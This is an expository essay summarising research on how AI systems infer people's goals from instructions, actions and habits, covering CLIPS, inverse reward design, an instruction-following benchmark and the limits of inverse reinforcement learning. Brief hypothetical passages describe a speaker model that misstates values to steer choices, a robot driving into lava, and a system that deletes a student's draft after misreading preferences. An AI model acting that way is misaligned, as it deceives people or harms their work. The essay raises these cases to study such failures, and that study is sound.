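The walk and the words together point to the yellow gem, though neither is enough alone. The robot should therefore bring the red key that helps the player reach it. CLIPS did so in the actual problem, where a literal interpreter might have brought either of the other two. In another problem, the player asked for a single red key but needed two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetched both.

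When the goal remains uncertain, the robot picks the action with the lowest expected cost across the possible goals. In one problem, the player asks it to unlock a red door, and there are two. Door 2 is the quickest way to the blue gem, the more likely goal, but opening it would put the green gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both. If the blue gem has a probability of 2/3, and reaching it takes 8 steps through Door 2 or 10 through Door 3, while the green gem takes 10 steps through Door 3 and failing to reach it has a cost of 100, then Door 2 has an expected cost of about 39, compared with 10 for Door 3. CLIPS opened Door 3. A version that picked one goal at random, weighted by probability, and acted on it opened Door 2 66% of the time.

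### How much the combination helps

The researchers wrote 30 problems for the gem game and compared CLIPS with several alternatives. Two were versions of CLIPS, one without the words and one without the movements. Two were literal interpreters, which used only the instruction and the layout. One picked any key or door that fitted the words, and the other picked whichever took least effort. The researchers also tested GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, and asked 100 people to judge the problems. In the table, precision is the share of a method's chosen help that was right, and recall is the share of the right help that it chose.

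| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal, least effort | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| Literal, any match | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |

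Guessing among four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so the actions-only version and GPT-4V were barely better than chance. CLIPS's inferences also correlated closely with people's, at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for the choice of help. In 25 household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

The researchers deliberately wrote ambiguous or incomplete instructions, so literal interpreters were bound to struggle, and the results don't show how often people talk this way. The comparison with GPT-4V is also uneven. CLIPS had an exact symbolic map of each grid, while GPT-4V had to work from a still picture and often misread which gems were behind which doors.

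The language models are also old. The GPT-4V version was a preview from November 2023. In the gem game, CLIPS used curie, a small model from the original GPT-3 family that OpenAI had shut down by January 2024, and the literal interpreters used text-davinci-002. Both used davinci-002 in the household problems. The experiment is good evidence that words and movements are worth combining, but it gives very little indication of how well a current multimodal model would do.

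The poor actions-only result also depends on when the robot stops learning. In the main test, it stopped updating its beliefs once the player had spoken. When it could keep updating as the player moved, its precision rose from 0.43 to 0.88, and its plans were only 1.15 times as long as those of CLIPS in the main test. Much of what the player said would have become obvious later, so a large part of the benefit of words came from letting the robot start helping sooner.

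*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, found something similar for onlookers. In the study, 120 people watched a human and a robot work together, but only half of them saw the instruction. The model, which also used curie, correlated with people's guesses at 0.96, and instructions led to quicker and more confident inferences. It treated the human and the robot as a single mind with a shared plan. The researchers admitted this was odd, since two people who already share a plan don't need to discuss it, but it meant the observer didn't have to model what each partner believed about the other.

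### Instructions for now, descriptions for later

CLIPS infers what a person wants in the present task. A robot that will also act for them later needs to know more, and the way they phrase a request may reveal how much they are trying to teach it.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compared instructions with descriptions in a game about picking mushrooms. A guide who knows which mushrooms are good can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "blue is worth −2". The instruction tells the listener what to do if that mushroom is available, while the description gives the value of one feature and so applies to many mushrooms.

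Which is better depends on the *horizon H*, the number of choices the listener will make after hearing the message. The guide knows which mushrooms are in the first patch but not what will grow in later ones. If *U*<sub>now</sub> is the reward the listener can expect in the first patch and *U*<sub>later</sub> is the average they can expect in an unknown one, the message is worth

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{now}} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{later}}$$

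In this example, there are nine kinds of mushroom, one for each combination of three colours and three patterns. Green adds 2 points, blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1, while red and plain make no difference. The first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red mushroom (−1) and a spotted blue mushroom (−1). Each later patch has three different kinds drawn at random. The listener follows the message and chooses at random between mushrooms that the message doesn't distinguish.

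| Message | Now | Later | *H* = 1 | *H* = 2 | *H* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.33 | 1.29 | −0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |

The instruction is best for one or two choices. For four, the guide should talk about green mushrooms, even though none are in front of them. In Sumers and colleagues' simulations, speakers also shifted from instructions to descriptions as the number of choices grew.

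A listener can run this reasoning backwards. An instruction suggests that the speaker cares mainly about the present choice, while a description suggests that they are thinking further ahead. If the listener doesn't know the horizon, it can infer it together with the reward weights *w*. Given the first patch *s* and the message *u*,

$$P(w \mid s, u) \propto \sum_H P(u \mid w, s, H)\,P(H)\,P(w)$$

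In an experiment testing this, 99 people acted as guides for tourists, choosing messages from menus. Each tourist would visit the patch on the screen and then zero, one or three unknown patches. Guides generally preferred instructions for tourists who would visit only one patch and descriptions for the rest, and all but three guides used both.

The researchers then gave the guides' 2,772 messages to several artificial listeners and measured how well each would choose in later patches. A perfect listener would average 1.75 points. A literal listener averaged 0.79, and two pragmatic listeners that assumed a fixed horizon averaged 0.83 and 0.91. One given the true horizon averaged 0.93, and one that inferred it averaged 0.94. This last difference is tiny but statistically reliable, and suggests guides did not always plan for exactly the horizon the researchers had given them. When the listeners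 also learned from experience, the one that inferred the horizon lost 9.55 points over 25 choices compared with always choosing the best mushroom, while a learner with no messages lost 12.14.

A listener can misread an instruction by misjudging the speaker's horizon, or how far ahead the speaker is thinking. In simulations in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), some speakers considered only the immediate situation. A pragmatic listener that assumed they were thinking further ahead generalised too much and did worse than a literal listener. It made the same mistake as someone who sees a person walking on the pavement and concludes that they are teaching others to keep off the grass. A listener that inferred the speaker's horizon avoided this mistake but learned more cautiously.

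The guides were also more honest than the speaker model. The model only maximizes the listener's reward, so it will describe spots as worth 2 when they are worth 1 if the exaggeration leads to a better choice. The guides regularly picked the true description even when a false one would have earned more. A listener that accounted for this could learn more from each message. But honesty was simple in this experiment because the menus offered exact values for single features and everyone agreed on what the words meant.

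### What asking for one flight reveals

Ordinary requests usually mix instruction with description. A traveller who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" is choosing a flight, but also mentioning the airline when they could have mentioned the price. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) examines how much a booking system could learn from that choice of words.

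Suppose that the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive. A system that learns only from the booking might conclude that the traveller likes expensive flights. The wording suggests that JetBlue mattered more, and it leaves open whether they would rather pay less. Lin and colleagues capture both sources of evidence in a model of the speaker:

$$P(u \mid v, F) = \alpha\,P_{\text{booking}}(u \mid v, F) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{tastes}}(u \mid v)$$

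Here *v* stands for the traveller's preferences and *F* for the flights on offer. The first term covers words the traveller picks to get the right flight booked now, and the second covers words that describe what they like in general. The weight α, called nearsightedness, plays a similar role to the horizon.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of traveller, one who cares about flying JetBlue and one who cares about flying in expensive comfort. Both want the same flight, and either "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight" would identify it. If they only wanted to identify it, both would use each phrase half the time. If they were describing their tastes, the JetBlue fan would say "the JetBlue flight" 90% of the time and the other traveller 10%. Given "the JetBlue flight", a system with α = 1 treats the phrase as only identifying the flight, so the probability that the speaker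 is a JetBlue fan stays at 0.5. With α = 0, the system treats the phrase as describing the speaker's tastes, and the probability rises to 0.9. With α = 0.5, the probability is 0.7.

Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 messages from online workers who played a booking game in pairs. One player received made-up preferences over eight features of a flight, such as the airline, price and number of stops. In each round, that player saw three flights and could describe the best one to a partner. The partner earned more points for later booking the right flight without asking. Some messages were useful only once, such as "i like the flight that is $64". In others, players tried to cover many preferences at once. One long message ruled out JetBlue, favoured Delta and mentioned price and the number of stops.

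The table shows how often each model then picked the best flight from new sets of three, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

| What the model learned from | Accuracy on new flights |
|---|---|
| The flight the words referred to | 52.8% |
| The words as a description of preferences | 57.8% |
| Both, with α = 0.5 | 59.1% |

Knowing three of the eight preferences perfectly, and nothing about the rest, would give 60.2%. The words were most useful at first, because people tended to mention the features they cared about most. But people kept mentioning the same features, while each new flight gave some information about all eight preferences.

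Combining the two sources improves accuracy by only 1.3 points over words alone, partly because one value of α has to cover very different messages. If the system could pick the right source in each round, its accuracy would rise to 62.9%. Lin and colleagues use the request "i like the cheap jetblue flight" to show why this is difficult. The speaker may like JetBlue, or the airline's name may just be the easiest way to point to a cheap flight.

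The game probably makes words look more revealing than they would be at a real booking desk. Players earned more if their partner could book without help in later rounds, so they had a reason to describe their tastes. The researchers also tested the models on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the partners had communicated best. A real traveller who needs to be in Boston by noon may name JetBlue without preferring it, because it has the only morning flight.

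### A written reward as an instruction

Programmers who write a reward function for a robot are also giving it an instruction. They usually write it with particular situations in mind, and a robot that applies it literally in every situation can go badly wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations it was designed for.

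In their example, Alice is programming a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours dirt over grass. She doesn't consider that there might be lava. When the robot reaches a field of lava, the reward function gives it no sensible guidance, and if the robot takes the function literally, it may drive straight in.

An inverse reward design robot assumes only that Alice chose a reward function that would produce good behaviour in the world she had in mind. If *w̃* are the weights she wrote down, *w* the weights that represent what she really wants, and *M̃* the world she was designing for, then

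$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\big]\Big)$$

where ξ is a path that a robot would take in *M̃* if it followed *w̃*, and φ counts the features of that path, such as squares of grass. A person who is good at designing rewards has a high β. The robot applies Bayes' rule to find *w*.

There was no lava in *M̃*, so any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from Alice's reward function, even if she gave lava a weight of zero. It does learn about grass, because a different weight on grass would have changed its path there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare Alice to a speaker in a model of pragmatic language. In Sumers and colleagues' terms, a listener who knows the speaker's horizon is doing inverse reward design with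 words.

A robot can account for its uncertainty about lava and still cross it. Suppose it assigns equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that plans by the average will treat lava as harmless and take a shortcut across it. In the experiment, the robot instead planned for the worst of several plausible reward functions, and it went around the lava.

The inverse reward design robot was trained on grids with no lava and tested on grids that were 5% lava. It crossed lava less often than a robot that took its reward function literally, even when it had no sensor that specifically identified lava. It also coped better when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, heading for the target that both recognised. The method worked less well when Alice's reward function relied on a classifier that sorted each square into a known type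 of terrain. This made it harder for the robot to work out which reward functions fitted the behaviour she had in mind and how unsure it should be about them.

But a robot that avoids everything its designer didn't think of will also avoid good surprises, such as a second pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected robots would need to ask their designers questions. They also assumed designers make random errors, left systematic ones for later work, and didn't test the method with human designers. The method also requires knowing what the designer could have written. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) treats that set of options as known, along with how the robot behaves under each one.

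The same reasoning applies to rules written in ordinary language. A shop that tells its chatbot to recommend an extended warranty to every customer was probably not thinking of a customer who writes to report that their toaster started a fire. The rule is good evidence of what the shop wants in a routine sale, but weak evidence of what it wants in this case.

### When the usual inference fails

All these methods let a system infer meaning beyond the words, so it also needs to notice when to stop. Grice's test for an implicature is that a speaker can cancel it without taking back what they said. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test of language models.

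The model builds structures out of coloured blocks for two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa, who both sometimes leave out details. In one instruction, for example, the speaker asks for a stack of three green blocks and then for "a yellow stack" beside it. The natural guess is that the yellow stack should also be three blocks high. This kind of guess is always right with Pia, but with Lisa it is wrong on eight of the twelve incomplete instructions, although anything she does specify is reliable. Each speaker also gives eight complete instructions. After each structure, the model sees what the speaker wanted, so it can learn that such guesses are reliable for Pia but not for Lisa.

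Bila and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. In the first experiment, the models built each structure and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In the second, they could ask one question about each instruction. They gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question.

Under those rules, asking is worthwhile whenever a guess has less than a 75% chance of being right, so a builder should guess what Pia means and ask Lisa. The next table shows what three strategies would earn over 20 instructions from each speaker, if the builder made no other mistakes and knew from the start what each speaker was like.

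| Strategy | Points with Pia | Points with Lisa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Ask whenever something is missing | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Ask only Lisa | 200 | 140 | 340 |

None of the models found the third strategy. The first two columns of figures below come from the first experiment and the others from the second.

| Model | Made the usual guess with Pia | Made the usual guess with Lisa | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy |
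|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 inferred too much from the instructions. In the first experiment, its confidence in incomplete instructions was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, so it evidently distinguished between the two speakers. Yet in the second experiment it almost never asked Lisa anything. Gemini asked too often, questioning nearly every gap even when Pia's habits made the answer predictable. Claude also asked both speakers about most gaps, and its confidence hardly differed between them.

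The models kept literal content separate from inference. They were just as confident in complete instructions from Lisa as in those from Pia, so they didn't treat her as unreliable about everything. But when asked to compare the two speakers, their answers tended to describe Lisa as leaving out more information. Both speakers left out the same amount, but they differed in whether the missing part could be guessed.

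People told the speakers apart better than the models did. In a related study with the same instructions, 40 participants, half of the sample, asked at least one question. They asked on 37.1% of trials with Lisa, whose instructions called for questions, and 27.5% of trials with Pia, even though nobody answered them. Their overall rate can't be compared with the models' because they didn't lose points for asking.

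The results for questions come from little data, since the table's averages fit the reported total of 168 questions only if each model played four sessions. The task also covers only one way of withdrawing an inference. Lisa never says "but make the yellow stack shorter", which would cancel the guess, so the models have to learn from a string of failures. A wrong guess about blocks affects only that trial, whereas a wrong guess about what a user values could affect many later answers.

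### How developers want models to read instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, including how far they should go beyond a user's words. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. This lets them use good judgment in situations the instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Instructions still come first in ordinary cases, because OpenAI treats them as normally the clearest signal of what people value.

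This is close to the position of researchers who build pragmatic interpreters. An instruction is strong but incomplete evidence of a person's values. The revised Spec also has a new subsection called "consider context carefully". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what someone intends and prefers. The plates on the table and a traveller's earlier bookings would both be evidence of this kind.

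OpenAI presents this as an aim. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, says the company's current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. The report compares OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's use of a constitution, a written set of principles, to guide its Claude models.

Written guidance of this kind also needs good examples, because "understand the user's intent" gives a model little help with a request that has two plausible readings. Mowshowitz (2026), in the commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example based on Bila and colleagues' task might be more useful. Two people would make the same incomplete request, and the model should guess what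 one of them wants but ask the other.

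## The commuter who ignores a shortcut: habit or preference

A man has driven home from work by the same road for months. The city opens a shortcut that would save him five minutes, but that evening he takes the old road again. He may prefer the old road, perhaps for its view of the river. He may not know about the shortcut. Or he may have driven home out of habit, without thinking about the route. A navigation app should keep suggesting the old road if he prefers it, but in the other two cases it should suggest the shortcut.

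### Stored values and fresh plans

Researchers often model habit and planning as two ways of working out what an action is worth. In model-free learning, which stands for habit, the learner keeps a running estimate of how rewarding each action has been. After taking action *a* in situation *s* and getting reward *r*, it updates the estimate by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[r - Q(s,a)]$$

where η is how fast it learns. In model-based learning, which stands for planning, the learner remembers what each action leads to and works out its value when needed. For a single step, this is

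$$Q(s,a) = \sum_o P(o \mid s,a)\,V(o)$$

where *V(o)* is what outcome *o* is worth now. Planning several steps ahead takes time and effort, while looking up a stored value takes very little. But a stored value changes only when the learner takes the action again and experiences the result.

Researchers use the devaluation test to check whether an animal is planning or relying on a stored value. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which Adams trained rats to press a lever for food. He then removed the lever and paired the food with illness. When he returned the lever, moderately trained rats no longer pressed it, but heavily trained rats did. Suppose the illness lowers the food's value from 1 to −1. A rat that plans works out that pressing is now worth −1, but a rat that relies on a stored value still has it at 1, because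 nothing bad has ever followed a press. Researchers give no food during the final test, so the rats cannot learn the new value by pressing.

Long training does not reliably produce habits, although the usual explanation is that planning controls behaviour at first and habit takes over as the stored values become more accurate. Eder and Dignath (2019) point out in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* that in many studies even extensively trained animals still responded to devaluation. Brief training does not guarantee planning either. Iguchi et al. (2017) found in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* that rats responded to devaluation after eight days of training, but not after two or sixteen.

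The change in value also has to be large enough to matter to the person; otherwise, carrying on as before doesn't show a habit. Eder and Dignath discuss a study in which smokers who had just had a cigarette still worked for more, perhaps because they knew they would soon want another. In a different experiment, researchers spoiled one of two lemonades with a foul-tasting additive, and people switched to working for the other one. The commuter who ignores the shortcut may not care about saving five minutes.

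If a habit stores past rewards, it at least records what the person used to find rewarding. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, casts doubt on whether habits store rewards. She reanalysed seven datasets in which 594 people learned by trial and error which action was right for each item. The best explanation combined working memory with a slow process that strengthened whatever the person had done, right or wrong. When people had many items to remember, they hardly avoided their own earlier mistakes.

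*Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* gives a simple formula for a habit of this kind. Each time the person takes action *a*, its habit strength *H* rises by

$$H(a) \leftarrow H(a) + \alpha\,[1 - H(a)]$$

and the strengths of the other actions fall towards zero. If *H* starts at 0.5 and α is 0.2, ten repetitions raise it to about 0.95, even if none of them brought any reward. In Collins's simulations, such a process still produced good habits when working memory guided enough of the choices towards what paid off. A habit of this kind is evidence of someone's values only because of the deliberate choices that helped to form it. The later repetitions add very little.

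### What onlookers expect

Gershman and colleagues tested whether people allow for habit when they predict what someone else will do. In their first experiment, 264 adults looked at a map and saw a commuter take the shortest route home either two or eight times. A shortcut then opened. Of those who had seen two trips, 94% expected him to take the shortcut, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight. The researchers then told everyone that he had taken the old route and asked why. Habit, routine or something similar appeared in 43% of explanations after two trips and 57% after eight.

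Repetition made a difference, but not necessarily because people were thinking about habit. Gershman and colleagues note that someone who has seen a man take a route eight times may also be more confident that he likes it. They therefore told 51 other people that the commuter might form a habit, and asked how likely he was to take the shortcut after 5 to 100 days. These people's estimates of the chance that he would stick to the old route rose with the number of days and levelled off near one half. When the researchers asked 33 more people without mentioning habit, the estimates did not reliably rise.

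These figures measure what observers believe about an imaginary commuter, and nobody in the experiments formed a habit, so the figures cannot show how habitual real commuters are. For a rough comparison, Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which, after repeating a route nine times, most participants overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available. This suggests that observers overestimate how much people plan, but navigating a virtual maze differs from driving home, and the researchers leave the question open.

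People expected habit more readily in a story about a door knob. A new employee learns that his office door will jam if he turns the knob counter-clockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely counter-clockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise, the correct direction). The table shows their average predictions.

| What he does at the door | Knobs at home turn clockwise | Knobs at home turn counter-clockwise |
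|---|---|---|
| Not described | 83 | 41 |
| Turns the knob at once | 85 | 33 |
| Hesitates first | 84 | 64 |

Participants also took mental load into account. Across both kinds of home, their predictions averaged 67 when the man was undistracted and 54 when he was thinking hard about a meeting. When told he had turned the knob the wrong way, 32 of 41 attributed the mistake to habit if his knobs at home turned that way, compared with 9 of 41 if they did not. They also blamed him less when his knobs at home could explain the mistake.

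These expectations fit the research on real habits. People plan less when their working memory is busy, and planned choices take longer. Onlookers seem to understand habit reasonably well but may not think to apply that understanding to somebody driving home.

### How repetition becomes a preference

A standard IRL system has no theory of habit at all. Suppose that the commuter knows about the shortcut but takes the old road on nine evenings out of ten. If *v* is how much he likes the old road for itself, measured in minutes of driving, the Boltzmann model gives

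$$\ln\frac{P(\text{old road})}{P(\text{shortcut})} = \beta\,(v - 5)$$

With β at 0.5 per minute, the system infers that *v* is about 9.4 minutes. If his habit then strengthens until he takes the old road 99 times in 100, the inferred *v* rises to about 14.2. The estimate of how much he likes the road has grown by about half, although only his habit has changed. An app that relied on this figure would send him home by the old road even if the shortcut saved him twelve minutes.

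As Milli and Dragan pointed out, good predictions do not guarantee good inferences, so checking how well the system predicts the commuter's route would not reveal the mistake. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

### The same behaviour from opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They write *R* for a person's reward function, *p* for the planner, which is whatever process turns values into behaviour, and π for the person's policy, which is what they would do in every situation. An observer who knows the whole policy still has to find a pair that satisfies

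$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function can be paired with a planner to produce the policy π, because there is always a planner that outputs π whatever the reward is.

An obvious response is to apply Occam's razor and choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that this favours absurd explanations. For the commuter, they would include these three:

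| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | He follows his routine whatever he wants |
| To do exactly what he does at each moment | He picks what he wants most at that moment |
| To avoid exactly what he does at each moment | He picks what he wants least at that moment |

In an extreme version of the habit reading, the commuter wants nothing and follows a routine, while in an extreme version of the preference reading, he wants exactly what he does. Given a description of his behaviour, a programmer could write either explanation in a few extra lines. Both are therefore nearly as short as an explanation can be, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

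One sensible explanation is that the man wants to get home quickly and plans well except when habit takes over. He would behave the same way if he wanted to get home slowly and was systematically bad at getting what he wanted. Reversing both the reward and the planner makes the program only slightly longer, and watching him for longer cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict the same behaviour in every situation.

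Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, on the grounds that human biases are complicated, people disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple formula for it. These arguments are weaker, because an explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce equally complicated behaviour. If something like goals and habits generates what people do, describing them may take less space than producing the same behaviour any other way. Similar arguments would imply that simplicity cannot help physicists separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions.

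This reply does not rule out the mirror-image explanation. If reversing both parts adds three bits to the program, and each extra bit halves the prior probability, the sensible explanation is favoured by only eight to one. Observing more of the commuter's behaviour would not improve those odds.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Assuming that people usually get closer to what they want than further from it would rule out the mirror image, a commuter who consistently acts against their own preferences. It would not show whether the commuter ignores the shortcut out of habit or because they like the river, since both are ordinary.

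Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a system could learn from data how a person plans, given a few added assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the system already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. In their simulations, learning the person's way of planning could give better results than assuming the wrong one. But the system approximated planning with a neural network, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit.

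Habit makes it less plausible that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. A man may drive home without thinking but plan carefully when he visits a friend across town. Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Rawat and Rust report another assumption that would determine the reward exactly, which is that some known way of behaving has zero expected reward in every situation. This assumption removes the ambiguity that remains once the human model is right, but it does not show whether the man is acting out of habit.

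### Evidence that separates habit from preference

We would learn more by changing what the man gets from each road than by watching him repeat the same trip. Suppose a colleague shows him the shortcut. If he hadn't known about it, he should start using it. If he stays on the old road and the city then builds a fence that hides the river, a man who liked the view should switch, while a man with a strong habit will probably stay. Say the chance of staying is 0.2 if he liked the view and 0.8 if he is acting out of habit. If we start with even odds, seeing him take the old road one evening after the fence goes up raises the probability of habit to 0.8. The mixture of human models described earlier would then put more weight on habit.

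A change of setting can also help distinguish habit from preference. Eder and Dignath describe a man who always has a beer when he gets home from work. If he drinks it out of habit, he would not have it at another time or place. If he drinks to get drunk, another drink with the same effect would do. If the commuter chooses riverside roads in a city that is new to him, he probably likes rivers.

Evidence about how somebody reached a decision can also distinguish between explanations that fit the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. Somebody who could inspect her reasoning, and knew what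 its parts stood for, could tell which she wanted.

Response times are a rough guide to whether a choice came from habit or planning. Hesitation suggests planning, but a quick choice is ambiguous, because people also decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option. Tests of habit can also pick up other differences between people. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, the usual estimate of the balance between model-free and model-based control correlated at −0.41 with working memory, so people with less working memory looked more habitual. The response-time measures were nearly unrelated to working memory; the largest correlation was 0.16.

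### Inferring what a tempted person wants

Evans and colleagues built a system that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. They studied hyperbolic discounting, a bias in which an outcome *d* days away is worth 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. With *k* at 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. When the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when the day comes.

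In the researchers' example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She did not foresee the temptation. Beth has similar preferences but knows herself better, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A system that assumes people choose optimally apart from random errors has trouble explaining either route, because neither is an efficient way to reach a favourite restaurant.

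The system uses Bayes' rule to jointly infer a person's preferences, beliefs, discount rate, random error and awareness of their own bias. In one test, it was given three trips by the same person, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café, which the person reached by a longer route. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points.

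Both figures are close to even, which seems sensible after three meals. They show that the most frequent choice need not be the preferred one, but they can't establish whether the system was right, because the diner was imaginary and had no true preference. Evans and colleagues used human judgment as their standard and list finding an alternative as a priority. Gershman and colleagues' results add a reason to find one, since people who rarely think of habit would not mark down a system that ignored it.

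This system has no model of habit, so it would have to explain a routine visit to the doughnut shop as temptation, preference, a false belief or noise. Assuming the wrong bias can do harm. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who underestimates how long a paper will take, works through several nights and misses the deadline. A system that explained this by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

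### Models that include habit

Some recent models represent habit explicitly. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents*, built simulated characters that choose the action with the highest value of

$$U(a) = w^G\,\bar{Q}(a) + w^H H(a), \qquad w^G = \rho\,(1-F), \quad w^H = 1 - w^G$$

Here *Q̄* measures how well an action serves the character's goal and *H* is habit strength. The parameter ρ is the character's general tendency to plan, and *F* rises with stress, exhaustion and mental load.

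Suppose the shortcut has a *Q̄* of 0.9 and no habit strength, the old road has a *Q̄* of 0.6 and a habit strength of 0.8, and ρ is 0.8. When the commuter is rested and *F* is 0, the shortcut scores 0.72 and the old road 0.64, so he takes the shortcut. When he is tired and *F* is 0.5, the shortcut scores 0.36 and the old road 0.72, so he takes the old road. His choices when rested are therefore better evidence of what he wants. But Bao and colleagues use the formula to generate behaviour, not to infer values. A system that inferred his values from his driving would have to estimate *Q̄*, *H*, ρ and *F* from the same record, and many combinations would fit it.

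*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes routines as short computer programs, such as one that waits for a green light and then goes. A language model writes candidate programs, and the system uses Bayes' rule to weigh them against observed behavior. It predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than competing methods, and predicted human players' actions in a grid game about as well as people did. The method suits habits well because a program can describe a routine without attributing any goal to the person. For the same reason, it could predict that the commuter will take the old road, but that prediction wouldn't indicate whether he would welcome a shortcut.

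Limited planning is a related problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of steps a person plans ahead vary with the situation. Beyond those steps, the model relies on learned estimates of value, much as a habit relies on stored ones. It predicted 64.7% of actions in a road-crossing game and 71.8% in a driving game, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method. However, the reward function it learned was consistent with the standard method's, so modeling planning better did not clearly change the conclusions about what people want.

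Most of these methods also treat a person's way of choosing as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and infers the preferences of someone still learning. That could help with habits, because a person's early choices in a new town probably involve more planning than the hundredth drive home. If a system gave every trip equal weight, the later repetitions would outweigh the more informative early trips. More simply, the navigation app could tell the man about the shortcut and, if he stays on the old road, ask whether he likes it.

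## Clicks on a recommendation feed

A video app could ask people what they like, but it is easier to record what they click, skip and watch to the end. Suppose a woman clicks on a video about restoring old pianos. The app records the same click whether she is interested in the video, finds the picture hard to resist and regrets clicking ten minutes later, or cares little about this particular video but wants the app to show her more about pianos.

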